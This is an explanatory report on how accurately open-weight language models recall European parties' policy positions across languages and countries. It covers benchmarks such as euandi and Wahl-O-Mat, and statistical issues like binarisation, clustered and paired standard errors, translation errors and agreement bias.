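# How accurately open language models handle politics across European languages and countries

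## The models, the languages and the political tasks

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Chat models are language models that respond to requests, and people ask them political questions, such as what a party wants on migration, how a vote went or which parties are running in an election. How often the replies are right can depend on the language of the question and the country and party it concerns. All three vary widely in the European Union, which has 27 member states and 24 official languages.

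Some chat models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights and run them. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers, usually billions of them, learned in training and used to turn a question into an answer. Current open-weight models include the Chinese GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the French Mistral-Large-3 and Google's Gemma-4-26B. People can use closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, only through the owner's website or programming interface.

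*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of open-weight models do not release the training data and often disclose little about it beyond its size. An outsider can put the same questions to such a model as often as needed, but usually cannot check how much Slovenian or Maltese news it was trained on.

### How developers make a chat model

Apertus is an exception. EPFL, ETH Zurich and their partners released it in 2025 with its data and code as well as its weights, so the stages of its training are publicly documented.

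In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Apertus's corpus contained 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was in languages other than English. Pretraining produces a base model. Most of what a chat model can recall about a party comes from this stage, but a base model is awkward to question because it continues a text and does not reliably answer it. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), a study of 15 models, left base models out of its political questionnaire because they did not keep to the answer format.

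Developers address that problem with instruction tuning, which means training the base model further on examples of requests and suitable replies until it follows requests and holds conversations. For Apertus, they used roughly four million examples.

Alignment then shapes how the chat model behaves, including what it declines to answer. Developers make political judgements most openly at this stage. The Apertus team separated about 73,000 prompts on ideologically contested subjects from some 380,000 ordinary ones. For the contested prompts, it had another language model grade candidate replies against a charter of eleven principles derived largely from Swiss constitutional values. With another charter, the same base model would have become a chat model that behaves differently.

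### Who runs open models

A public body, a newsroom or a volunteer project can run an open-weight model on its own machines, keep its users' questions away from outside companies, and train the model further for a language that the developer neglected. A single data-centre graphics card can be enough to run such a model. Chalkidis (2024), in *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation*, used one to test two open-weight models on the positions of European parties.

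Poland's national citizen app contains a chatbot that runs on PLLuM, a Polish language model, and offers a safer alternative to general-purpose chatbots for information about public services, according to the OECD's *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026). Interoperable Europe's *Public administrative tasks facilitated with open source* (2025) reports that the Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned and paid for PLLuM, and that some versions carry a fully open licence. The chatbot explains administrative procedures, not party programmes, but there is no technical barrier to someone else building an election guide on the openly licensed versions.

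That freedom also means that nobody controls every deployment. The company behind a closed model can correct a fault for all its users at once. Developers of open-weight models cannot recall them after release or guarantee that users will adopt an update, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Two apps may advertise the same model while one runs an older version and the other runs a copy that its operator has retrained to answer political questions it used to decline. An accuracy figure for "the model" may then not describe either app very well.

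### Parties, parliament and languages

EU citizens may write to EU institutions in any of the 24 official languages, and the institutions must reply in the same language. The EU presents this rule as part of its commitment to multilingualism, and a chatbot for citizens would have trouble meeting the expectation it creates.

Some European countries share a language, and some have more than one. Germans and Austrians share a language but vote for different parties. English is an official language in both Ireland and Malta, alongside Irish in Ireland and Maltese in Malta. Luxembourgish is an official language of Luxembourg but not of the EU, as the Court of Justice of the European Union explains in *The official languages of the European Union*. So a question in German could come from a voter in any of several countries, and a Maltese voter could reasonably ask in Maltese or English.

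Voters in each country elect members of the European Parliament from national parties. Most members then sit in European political groups, which are alliances of national parties with broadly similar views. The Parliament has 720 members and eight groups, including the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and the Greens/European Free Alliance. A group needs at least 23 members from at least seven countries.

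The European Parliament's eight groups would be easy enough for a model to learn, but the national parties are harder because there are so many. *The fragmentation of the European Parliament after the 2024 elections*, from the University of Navarra, puts the number of national lists that won seats in 2024 at around 200. A party's group is also only a rough guide to its views. Chalkidis and Brandl (2024), in *Llama meets EU*, describe the EPP and S&D as "big tent" parties, each with a broad spread of ideologies.

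Political scientists have built questionnaires, called voting advice applications, that match a voter's answers to the recorded positions of parties. The voter reacts to a series of statements, such as one proposing higher taxes on the wealthiest, and the software shows which parties come closest. One EU-wide application, EU&I (researchers usually write euandi), covered 284 parties in 2024. It drew 850,000 users in 30 days, according to the European University Institute's *Research helping citizens and citizens helping research* (2025). Researchers now also use its record of party positions to check models' answers.

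### Recalling a position and inferring one

Suppose Estonia had a party called the Coastal Union that supported free public transport for everyone under 25.

A researcher could ask a model whether the Estonian party Coastal Union would agree or disagree that public transport should be free for everyone under 25. This is a political knowledge task, because the model must answer from what it learned in training. The researcher could instead leave out the party's name, quote the party as saying "Nobody under 25 should have to pay for a bus or a train," and ask whether the writer would agree or disagree with the same statement. This is a political reasoning task, because the evidence is in the prompt and a model can answer correctly even if it has never encountered the Coastal Union.

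Chalkidis and Brandl tested Llama Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, in two settings. In one, the prompt gave a party's country and name. In the other, it gave a passage from the party's programme or public statements without the party's name. If the model did badly on names but well on passages, that would suggest it lacked information about the parties. Poor results on passages are harder to interpret, since the model may have misread the text or the text may be vague.

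Knowledge tasks also involve some guesswork. A model might have learned nothing about the Coastal Union's transport policy but still have learned that the party is left-wing, which is often enough for a good guess. Some guessing is unavoidable when the questionnaire is newer than the model. The two models that Chalkidis tested date from December 2023, and the questionnaire he used came out in May 2024.

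Chalkidis also tried a mixed design, adding an expert-chosen quotation to a prompt that already named the party. A correct answer shows that the combination works, but not whether the model relied on the name or the quotation.

### Language gap, country gap, party gap

The language gap is the difference in a model's accuracy on the same task in two languages. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using forbidden words, in all 24 official EU languages and six others. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model tested, scored 65.6 out of 100 in English and 40.5 in Irish. The games don't involve politics, so the result is only a reason to look for a language gap in political answers.

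A country gap is the difference in accuracy between questions about two countries, asked in the same language. Chalkidis found one when testing the open-weight model Mixtral in English. The model matched the recorded positions of French parties about 85% of the time and those of German, Italian and Spanish parties about 81% of the time. This gap is small, equal to about six answers when each country has five parties and 30 statements.

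The party gap is the difference in accuracy between questions about, or texts by, different parties. It was much wider in the same study, with Mixtral's accuracy ranging from about 50% to 95% depending on the European political group. For texts, *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) scored how closely Llama-3.1-70B's translations of European Parliament speeches matched a reference version. Speeches by the left-wing group scored 24.2 when translated into German, and those by the European Conservatives and Reformists scored 26.0. The scores differ far more between target languages (S&D speeches scored 41.6 in English and 14.5 in Estonian), but these are harder to compare because Estonian words take many endings, and one wrong ending loses the match for the whole word.

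A country's score is an average over its parties, so differences between countries partly reflect differences between the parties tested. If those parties are hard to predict, the country will score low even if the model has plenty of information about its politics.

Language and country are easier to separate if a study varies both. The percentages in this table are invented and show a model's accuracy on the same set of statements.

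| Language of the questions | About Irish parties | About Polish parties |
|---|---|---|
| English | 84% | 76% |
| Polish | 70% | 74% |

A study with questions only in English fills in only the top row. It correctly finds an eight-point country gap in favour of Irish parties, but it cannot detect that switching to Polish lowers accuracy by 14 points on Irish parties and only two on Polish ones, or that the country gap reverses in Polish. It would find the same eight-point gap if the bottom row were 84% and 76%, with no language gap, or 50% and 45%.

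Asking about each country in its own language matches what voters do, but it mixes the effects of language and country. It compares 84% with 74%, without showing how much of the ten-point difference comes from each. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) mostly paired them in this way in its audit of the 2024 European elections, with English queries for Ireland, Polish for Poland and Portuguese for Portugal. This is a sensible way to find out what voters in each place are likely to see, but it cannot explain why the answers differ. The audit did use one set of German queries for both Austria and Germany, so at least the language is constant between those two countries.

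Filling in the whole table requires translation, and a clumsy translation can make a model look weak in a language it handles well. Hakimov and colleagues make this objection to test sets that other researchers have machine-translated from English. It also applies to policy statements, where a small change of wording can change who agrees.

### Accuracy and political leaning

All of these gaps concern accuracy, meaning whether an answer matches the facts on record, and not political leaning, which is a model's tendency to endorse some positions over others. For example, a model asked whether the Coastal Union supports free transport for under-25s can be right or wrong. Asking it whether that policy is a good idea can reveal a leaning, but the question has no right answer and so does not test accuracy.

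A model's expressed political leaning and its knowledge of parties are easy to confuse because researchers often use the same questionnaires to test both. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* asked models to agree or disagree with statements from voting advice applications in five languages. If a model's replies shift between languages, its expressed leaning has shifted, but this doesn't show how well it knows any party. Chat models may also decline to answer. Llama Chat refused to give an opinion on any of the euandi statements until Chalkidis and Brandl rewrote its system prompt.

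A model's political leaning can still affect its accuracy. A model that attributes the position it favours to every party will score well on the parties that hold that position and badly on the rest. The resulting gap in accuracy between parties would not come from a lack of information about particular parties.

Voting recommendations are harder still to interpret. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash, a closed Google model, the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 German survey respondents and asked it to recommend a party for each. For most respondents, following the advice would have brought their vote closer to their policy views. Yet the model recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as did a standard formula that compares voters with parties issue by issue and gives more weight to the issues each voter cares about.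 It hardly ever recommended Die Linke, a left-wing party, or the BSW, which split from it. Wrong information about the parties, a political leaning or an odd way of weighing voters' priorities could each produce this pattern, and Atkinson and Saproza call the biases "extremely difficult to trace".

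## How an answer becomes an accuracy score

Researchers can check a model's answers against the recorded positions of parties, but there is no correct voting recommendation to compare them with. The best-known accuracy figures for European parties come from the euandi questionnaire, and one of its statements shows how researchers turn answers into a percentage.

### From a party's position to a right or wrong answer

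Researchers have tested models on two editions of euandi. The 2019 edition has 22 statements and covers 272 parties in 28 member states (Trechsel, Garzia and Cicchi, *euandi 2019 dataset*, 2019). The 2024 edition has 30 statements and covers 27 countries. Each edition uses the same statements in every country, and each recorded position comes with a quotation from the party's programme or public statements.

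One of the 2024 statements is in favour of gender quotas, such as a minimum share of posts for women. The European University Institute invites each party to place itself on a five-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". Experts on that country code the party's position separately, working down a ranked list of sources that starts with its current European manifesto. If the two answers differ, the institute asks the party for more evidence, but the experts make the final decision. For Germany's Christian Democrats (CDU), the recorded answer is "tend to agree".

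Chalkidis asked Mixtral whether the CDU would agree or disagree with the statement and offered five options, lettered (a) to (e). He wrote the opening words of the reply, up to the letter, to prevent a refusal or an off-topic answer. Mixtral's answer was (b), "tend to disagree", with the explanation that the CDU generally prefers voluntary measures.

Researchers then reduce the party's answer and the model's answer to agree or disagree, a step called binarisation. The CDU agreed with the statement about quotas, but Mixtral answered that it disagreed, so Mixtral's answer is wrong. Chalkidis binarised because the line between "tend to agree" and "completely agree" is open to interpretation. However, binarisation hides how large an error is. Mixtral also answered that Die Linke tended to disagree that European integration is a good thing, when the party completely agreed. That is a worse mistake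 than the one about quotas, but each counts as one wrong answer.

Neutral answers fit neither category. Chalkidis's percentages suggest that he left them out, since the scores for the national German parties are consistent with 28 to 30 answers each, but those for the European People's Party with only 21. Some of the model's own replies seem to be missing too. Its score for the Party of the European Left is consistent with 23 answers without extra context and 21 with web search, although the party's recorded positions were the same both times. Dropping a model's neutral replies makes a model that answers neutrally whenever it is unsure look more accurate than one that guesses. The remedy is to publish the number of dropped answers beside every score, with separate counts for the party's neutral positions, the model's neutral replies and refusals.

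The official record of parties' positions depends on judgement. When Chalkidis and Brandl coded German parties' 2019 positions by hand, they matched the official answers 75% of the time for the CDU and 90% for the Greens. A model may therefore be unable to reach 100% on a party like the CDU for reasons that have little to do with its own ability.

### Accuracy, gaps and guessing

Accuracy is the share of scored answers that match the record. Mixtral scored 69.0% on the CDU, which fits 20 right answers out of 29. The quota statement was one of the nine misses. Chalkidis averaged party scores like this one to get a score for each country.

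The table gives the usual formulas, where A is an accuracy, n is the number of scored answers and SE is a standard error. The standard error is roughly how far a score would typically move if researchers repeated the test with a different but comparable set of questions. The second and third examples use the previous section's invented figures for Irish parties, 84% in English and 70% in Polish.

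| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right answers ÷ n | 20 ÷ 29 = 69.0% |
| Absolute gap | A₁ − A₂ | 84% − 70% = 14 points |
| Score relative to English | A in the language ÷ A in English | 70 ÷ 84 = 83% |
| Standard error of an accuracy | √(A × (1 − A) ÷ n) | √(0.852 × 0.148 ÷ 180) = 2.6 points |
| Standard error of a gap | √(SE₁² + SE₂²) | √(2.6² + 2.9²) = 3.9 points |

The absolute formula works for language, country and party gaps, with a different pair of accuracies for each. The relative score makes sense only for languages, and it can make a model look better than it is. Random guessing gets half of agree-or-disagree questions right, so the model's 84% in English is 34 points better than guessing and its 70% in Polish is 20 points better. By that measure, it keeps 59% of its English performance in Polish, not 83%. A model that scored 60% in English and 57% in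 Polish would have a relative score of 95% but be of little use in either language. Studies that report ratios should also give the raw accuracies.

### Whether a four-point gap is real

Without added context, Mixtral scored 85.2% on French parties and 81.2% on German ones, which is the country gap described earlier. Chalkidis mentions five parties per country in his main text but lists six in his appendix. Six parties and 30 statements give at most 180 answers per country.

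Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The standard error is then 2.6 points for the French score, 2.9 for the German score, and 3.9 for the gap between them. A 95% confidence interval for the gap extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from a German lead of nearly 4 points to a French lead of nearly 12. If Mixtral were equally accurate on both countries, a gap at least this wide would still occur about three times in ten.

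The next step is to ask how many answers would settle the matter. Statisticians call a test's chance of detecting a real gap its power, and usually aim for 80%. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that, for two unrelated sets of answers, comes down to this:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [A₁(1 − A₁) + A₂(1 − A₂)] ÷ (A₁ − A₂)²

For 85.2% and 81.2%, a researcher would need about 1,370 independent answers per country. With six parties, that means about 230 statements, and experts would have to code every party on each one. With the 180 answers available, the gap would have to be about 11 points for the test to have the same chance of finding it.

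Gaps between parties are based on even fewer answers, at most 30 per party, but they can be too large to be likely by chance. Mixtral's 27-point gap between the CDU and the German Greens has a standard error of about 9 points. However, it is the widest of the 15 gaps between pairs of the six parties, and picking the widest tends to exaggerate the true difference.

The problem grows with the number of comparisons. With 27 countries there are 351 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about 18 of them would look significantly different even if the model handled every country equally well. Standard corrections require stronger evidence for each difference as the number of comparisons rises. *evalci* (2026), a software library for analysing model tests, applies these corrections to all the comparisons, so a researcher cannot correct only for the ones that end up in the report.

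### Shared statements and paired comparisons

Those calculations treat the 180 answers as independent, which they are not. Six French parties answered the same 30 statements. One statement calls the euro a bad thing, and a model that misreads the negative wording could get it wrong for several parties. Answers about the same party are also correlated, because a model that is wrong about a party in general will probably miss several of its positions.

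Statisticians call such groups clusters. If answers within a cluster tend to be right or wrong together, each adds less information than an answer to an unrelated question would. Miller's formula for clustered standard errors accounts for this correlation. When he treated the translations of each problem in MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems in ten languages, as a cluster, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test with many questions per passage, clustering tripled the standard error.

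Sharing statements also has an advantage. If a statement is hard for both countries' parties, its difficulty pulls both scores down and largely cancels out of the gap. A paired comparison makes use of this. For each of the 30 statements, the researcher subtracts the share of German parties the model got right from the share of French parties it got right, then calculates the standard error from those 30 differences. Miller gives the general rule, where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores:

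SE of a paired gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Clustering raises the standard error, while pairing lowers it. Suppose answers about the same statement have a correlation of 0.2 within each country. With six parties, that doubles the variance (the square of the standard error). If the two countries' scores then have a correlation of 0.5 across statements, pairing halves the variance, and the standard error of Mixtral's four-point gap returns to about 3.9. Other correlations would make it larger or smaller. Readers can't work out the actual correlations from the published percentages, which is a good reason for researchers to release their results answer by answer.

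Pairing is most useful for measuring a language gap, because the party, the statement and the recorded answer can stay fixed while only the language changes. If a model gets 144 of 180 questions right in English and 126 in Polish, the ten-point gap has a standard error of 4.5 points when the two sets of results are treated as unrelated. But if the model got 30 right only in English and 12 right only in Polish, the paired standard error is 3.5 points. The other 138 questions had the same result in both languages, so they don't contribute to the gap. Kotawala compared pairs of models on shared questions in 40 cases and found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired formula.

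Asking each question in five wordings does not produce five times as many independent answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, with all their paraphrases, and measuring how much the result varies. A study that compares 23 languages with English also uses the same English answers 23 times, so an English run that scored high by chance would widen every gap. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that intervals can be too narrow when an analysis ignores such overlaps.

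Claims about European languages in general need still more caution, because five languages are a small sample and usually not a random one. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) found that standard errors rose considerably when the analysis treated the tested languages as a sample from a larger set.

### Wording and option order

Asking more questions reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a flaw that affects every question in the same way. The wording of the prompt is an obvious candidate. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) cites several studies which found that asking whether a model would "disagree or agree", instead of "agree or disagree", can change its answer. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* tested 15 models with a series of such changes, and only six passed at least half of the tests on average.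 That study measured the models' own opinions, but a model that favours the first option will also do so when asked about a party.

The remedy is to ask each question in several wordings, with the options in both orders, and to average the results for each question before comparing languages or countries. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a majority vote over paraphrases. A vote gives a single answer but hides the difference between a 3–2 split and a unanimous result, so the results should also include the spread of answers.

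The same prompt can produce different answers because chat models normally pick their words with some randomness. Asking each question several times helps up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, where the model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, asking four times instead of once halves the variance of the score. He advises against turning the randomness down to zero, which makes the replies repeatable but, in another of his examples, triples the variance that repetition cannot remove. Researchers who run an open-weight model can use a better method, reading the probability the model gives to each option letter. This needs no sampling, as long as the model answers before it starts reasoning.

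### Translation errors

A measured accuracy gap between languages is only as reliable as the test's translation. *XNLIeu* (2024), which tested whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another in Basque, reports a machine translation that turned "No, I live off campus" into a sentence meaning "I don't live off campus". In an agree-or-disagree test, a reversal like that marks correct answers as wrong. If a model would normally get a statement right for 84% of parties, reversing the statement lowers that to 16%, and one such statement in 30 lowers the overall score by more than two points.

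Smaller translation errors can also lower accuracy scores. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, examined general knowledge, science and maths tests that DeepL, a machine translation service, had translated into 20 EU languages. In one French item, "wrong" had become *faux*, which changed a question about morality into one about fact. Having at least one translation error was associated with a drop of 6 to 8 points in the chance of a right answer, even after they allowed for whether the model could answer the English original. They estimated that such errors lowered overall accuracy by about 4.3 points, which is more than enough to be mistaken for a modest difference in how well a model handles two languages. The association may have other causes, such as hard questions also being hard to translate.

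The ranking of the models hardly changed when Thellmann and colleagues estimated scores without the translation errors. A test with a flawed translation can therefore still show which of two models is better in Estonian, but it does not reliably show how much worse either model is in Estonian than in English.

The official wording is the sensible starting point for euandi, since the country teams translated the 2024 edition themselves and the European University Institute offers it in 25 languages. But using official translations doesn't guarantee that a gap between languages comes from the model. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) gave five models a 62-statement test of political leaning in English, Spanish and French, then repeated it with new translations and paraphrases. The models' measured positions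 still differed between languages, but the size of particular shifts, and sometimes their direction, depended on the version. A language gap in accuracy is much more likely to come from the model if it appears with two independent translations, both checked by native speakers for reversed meanings.

Translation errors can also affect studies that ask their questions only in English. Chalkidis asked every question in English but used Mixtral to translate the parties' supporting quotations. Any mistranslation would affect the tests that include those quotations in the prompt, possibly more for some countries than for others.

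### A tendency to agree

Suppose one party agrees with 21 of the 30 statements and another with 12. A model that always answers "agree" scores 70% on the first party and 40% on the second, a 30-point party gap that reflects no political knowledge. If the model answers "agree" more often in Spanish than in Finnish, this tendency also produces a language gap, with higher accuracy in Spanish for the first party and in Finnish for the second.

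Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. The researcher calculates the model's accuracy separately for statements the party supports and statements it opposes, then averages the two. A model that always agrees gets 100% on the supported statements and 0% on the opposed ones, so it scores 50% for every party. The score becomes unstable if a party opposes only three or four statements, and researchers should report when this is the case.

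Another option is to reverse half of the statements, so that the right answer is "agree" about as often as "disagree", but models may misread the reversed versions. *Stance Drift* (2026) tested whether models preserve a position when they pass on an argument. It found that they sometimes mishandled negation and often flipped the stance when a proposition contained a word such as "ban". Reversed statements therefore need testing in each language before anyone relies on them.

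### Outdated and memorised positions

Mixtral's answer about the CDU and quotas may once have been right. When Chalkidis let the model use web search, its answer changed to "tend to agree", with the explanation that the party had moved from opposing quotas to planning a 50% share for women by 2025. A model trained mostly on older text will give outdated answers more often for parties that have changed position recently. The resulting gap in accuracy between parties comes more from how old the information is than from how much of it there is.

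Researchers can check for this by putting the date in the question and by separating positions that have changed from those that have not. The European University Institute has combined its records for 2009, 2014 and 2019 into one file with more than 20,000 party positions. A model that keeps giving a party's 2014 answer to a question about 2019 has learned something about the party, but its information is out of date.

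The opposite problem is that a model may have already seen the answers. Chalkidis's models are older than the 2024 questionnaire, so they cannot have learned its recorded positions. But 22 of its 36 draft statements came from previous editions, whose records were already public. Newer models could also have learned from the 2024 record, including the copy that Chalkidis published.

Memorising a party's position is a kind of knowledge, but it is weak evidence of how the model will handle questions that aren't in euandi. The best remedy is to test the model on new statements coded after its training ended. If that isn't possible, researchers can score repeated and new statements separately. A much lower score on the new ones suggests memorisation, though new statements may simply be harder.

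### Answers that contradict their explanations

The option a model chooses can conflict with the explanation that follows. Chalkidis and Brandl found that this often happened with versions of Llama Chat they had trained further on speeches from different political groups. A model might choose "completely agree" and then argue against the statement, and an automatic scorer that reads only the option letter would not detect the contradiction.

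Chalkidis and Brandl read the explanations and coded them by hand. That is the most dependable remedy, but it is slow, and a multilingual test needs readers of every language. For later work, they propose a quicker remedy: having the model reason first and then choose an option. In Chalkidis's 2024 prompts the letter came first, so the explanation could not have informed it. With either order, researchers can check a sample of replies in each language and report how often the letter and the explanation conflict. When they do, there is a good case for scoring the explanation, because that is the part a voter would read.

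## Recalling what a party stands for from its name alone

The simplest test of political knowledge gives a model only a country, a party's name and a policy statement. Chalkidis and Brandl asked Llama Chat, for example, whether the German party Die Grünen would agree that the state should give unemployed workers more financial support. The model chose "tend to agree". Its explanation was that the Greens stand for social justice and so would probably want this.

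That explanation mentions only the Greens' general reputation, not any Green policy on unemployment. Guessing from reputation fails when a party departs from its reputation, as the CDU did when it accepted a women's quota. A name-only score therefore depends on how much the model has learned about a party and how typical the party's positions are.

### Llama Chat and the 2019 positions

Chalkidis and Brandl tested the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on the 22 euandi statements from 2019. They chose five parties each from Germany, France and Greece, asked every question in English and combined the results from three system prompts. Accuracy averaged 69.7% across the European political groups, compared with 50% for guessing.

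| Group | Germany | France | Greece | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | CDU 50.0% | Les Républicains 42.9% | New Democracy 50.0% | 47.6% |
| S&D (centre-left) | SPD 70.0% | Parti Socialiste 85.7% | PASOK 64.3% | 73.3% |
| Greens/EFA | Die Grünen 90.0% | Les Écologistes 72.7% | – | 81.3% |
| GUE/NGL (left) | Die Linke 80.0% | La France Insoumise 84.2% | Syriza 71.4% | 78.5% |
| ID (far right) | AfD 70.0% | Rassemblement National 70.0% | Golden Dawn 63.2% | 67.7% |
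| No group | – | – | Communist Party 82.4% | – |

For the three EPP parties, Llama Chat did no better than a coin toss. The Greens' average comes from only two parties, whose scores are 17 points apart, so it is weak evidence about green parties in general.

Average accuracy differs little between countries. The published averages are 72.0% for Germany, 71.1% for France and 70.5% for Greece, although the five Greek party scores average 66.3%. Even using that lower figure, the largest difference between countries is about six points, which could easily be chance with so few answers. PASOK's score, for instance, is consistent with nine right answers out of 14. The differences within each country are larger, with 32 to 43 points between the best and worst parties.

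The results by topic suggest one reason for the party gap. Two statements concern the environment. One supports green taxes to promote public transport, and the other supports renewable energy even if it costs more. Llama Chat scored 100% on this topic for six parties, all of them socialist, green or left-wing. It scored 0% for another six: the CDU, Les Républicains, New Democracy, the AfD, Golden Dawn and the Greek Communists. A model that answered "agree" for every party would produce this pattern if the first six parties supported the statements and the other six opposed them.

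That could be a green leaning or just a habit of agreeing, since both statements are worded in favour of the green policy. With only two statements, it could also be a coincidence. But the CDU's score on economic liberalisation was 25%, also well below what guessing would give. This suggests the model had a definite but mistaken idea of the party, though eight statements are too few to be sure.

### Mistral and Mixtral on the 2024 positions

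Chalkidis gave the name-only test to two newer open-weight models, using the 30 statements from 2024. Mistral 7B averaged 76% and the larger Mixtral 82%. He gives a figure of 64% for Llama 2, which was released only about six months earlier, so accuracy can improve quickly from one generation of models to the next.

This study, also in English, covered national parties in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, the four most populous member states, along with seven European-level parties. Mixtral's country averages were about 81% for Germany, Italy and Spain, but its party scores show that it was not equally reliable on the politics of all three.

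| Germany | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Die Grünen 96.4% | Greens and Left Alliance 96.6% | Vox 86.2% |
| AfD 86.2% | Five Star Movement 93.1% | Ahora Repúblicas 84.6% |
| SPD 82.8% | Lega 86.7% | PSOE 81.5% |
| Die Linke 82.8% | Partito Democratico 85.7% | Partido Popular 80.8% |
| FDP 70.0% | Forza Italia 64.0% | Sumar 75.0% |
| CDU 69.0% | Fratelli d'Italia 59.3% | |

Accuracy varies by about 11 points across the five Spanish parties and by 37 points across the Italian ones. Among the Italian parties, Mixtral was least accurate on Fratelli d'Italia, the party of the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. A lack of text is unlikely to explain that score, because a governing party in a large country gets plenty of press coverage. Mixtral was much more accurate on the Greens and Left Alliance, a far smaller party with more predictable views.

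Chalkidis's published examples fit the idea that Mixtral relied heavily on parties' reputations. It correctly answered that the AfD wants tighter immigration rules and that Emmanuel Macron's party, Renaissance, opposes higher taxes on the wealthiest. Anyone with a rough idea of the two parties could have guessed both answers. Its mistakes included the CDU's view of quotas and Die Linke's view of European integration, where the party's recorded position differed from the stereotype. Chalkidis chose these few examples as illustrations, so they can't show how common either kind of answer was.

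### German parties, large and small

A newer German benchmark is much larger, and its questions are in German. Bundesdruckerei, Germany's state-owned security printer, developed it to help public bodies choose a model. The company's staff report the results in *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) and describe the method more fully in *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026).

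The party positions come from Wahl-O-Mat, a voting advice application run by Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, which records each party's own answers. The benchmark covers every party that ran in the federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025, except where a party gave no position, for a total of 4,788 positions from 64 parties. The prompt names the party and the election year, and the model must choose "agree", "disagree" or "neutral".

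None of the 39 models came close to Mixtral's 82% on euandi. These are the ten best:

| Model | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Open | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 66.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Open | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 62.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Open | 61.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open | 61.0% |
| SauerkrautLM Mixtral 8x7B | Open | 60.7% |
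| DeepSeek R1 32B | Open | 60.1% |
| Always answering "agree" | – | 47.5% |

Mixtral 8x7B was among the 39 models but not in the top ten, so it scored no more than 60.1%, at least 21 points below its result for German parties on euandi. The scoring accounts for some of the difference. Parties were neutral on 12.8% of the Wahl-O-Mat statements, and a model that never chooses "neutral" gets those wrong. If it were right on 81.2% of the rest, it would score about 71% overall.

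The choice of parties probably accounts for much of the rest. Chalkidis tested six well-known German parties, while most of the 64 in Wahl-O-Mat have never won a seat in the Bundestag. Asking in German could also explain some of the difference, but the benchmark has no English version of the questions to compare against.

Dalerci and colleagues report one accuracy figure per model for all parties and elections together, so their results do not show a gap between parties either. A model could reach 67% by doing very well on the main parties and badly on the rest, or by being mediocre on all of them. The difference would matter to a voter choosing between the CDU and the SPD. The combined figure also hides any difference between elections. Both of the top models first came out before the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat, so they could have learned the recorded answers from earlier elections but not the 2025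 ones.

Larger models generally did better, especially among those from European developers. Dalerci and colleagues report a median score of 31.2% for small European models (up to 20 billion parameters) and about 58.7% for medium and large ones. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, so more than half of the small European models did worse than chance or only slightly better. Some may have given answers other than the three permitted, in which case their scores would understate their knowledge.

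Larger models did not always do better, though. GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4o, and Mistral Small 3.1 beat Mistral Large 3. European models had no advantage on European politics either, since the best one came fifth. SauerkrautLM, a version of Mixtral further trained by a German company, did better than the original, but the published ranking does not show by how much.

### When a model may say that it does not know

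These tests require an answer to every question, but a chatbot in ordinary use can avoid answering. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) gives examples involving German parties. When asked about the SPD and genetically modified plants, a GPT model said that views within the party can differ and change over time. When asked about the Greens and asylum for victims of gender-based violence, Mistral said that some members were in favour but that it was not official policy. A voter learns little from the first answer, and may not realise that the second needs checking.

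Offering "unknown" as an option lets a model express uncertainty. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) gave seven models this option when asking them to rate, on a four-level scale, how much emphasis Japanese and South Korean parties had placed on an issue in their manifestos. Claude Sonnet, a closed model, answered "unknown" in 54% of cases, and Mistral Large in 1%. Across all cases, Claude Sonnet gave the right level 21% of the time and Mistral Large 17%. When they did choose a level, Claude Sonnet was right about 45% of the time and Mistral Large still 17%. A user would be better served by Claude Sonnet, even though it declined more often.

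### Smaller countries and the left–right order

The euandi record for 2024 covers 27 countries, but the two name-only studies drew their national parties from only five of them, the four most populous and Greece. Some recent work on smaller member states measures models' political leaning rather than their knowledge of the parties. For example, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models' answers on 97 policy statements with the positions of eight Swedish parties before the 2026 election. All six models were nominally closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically significant.

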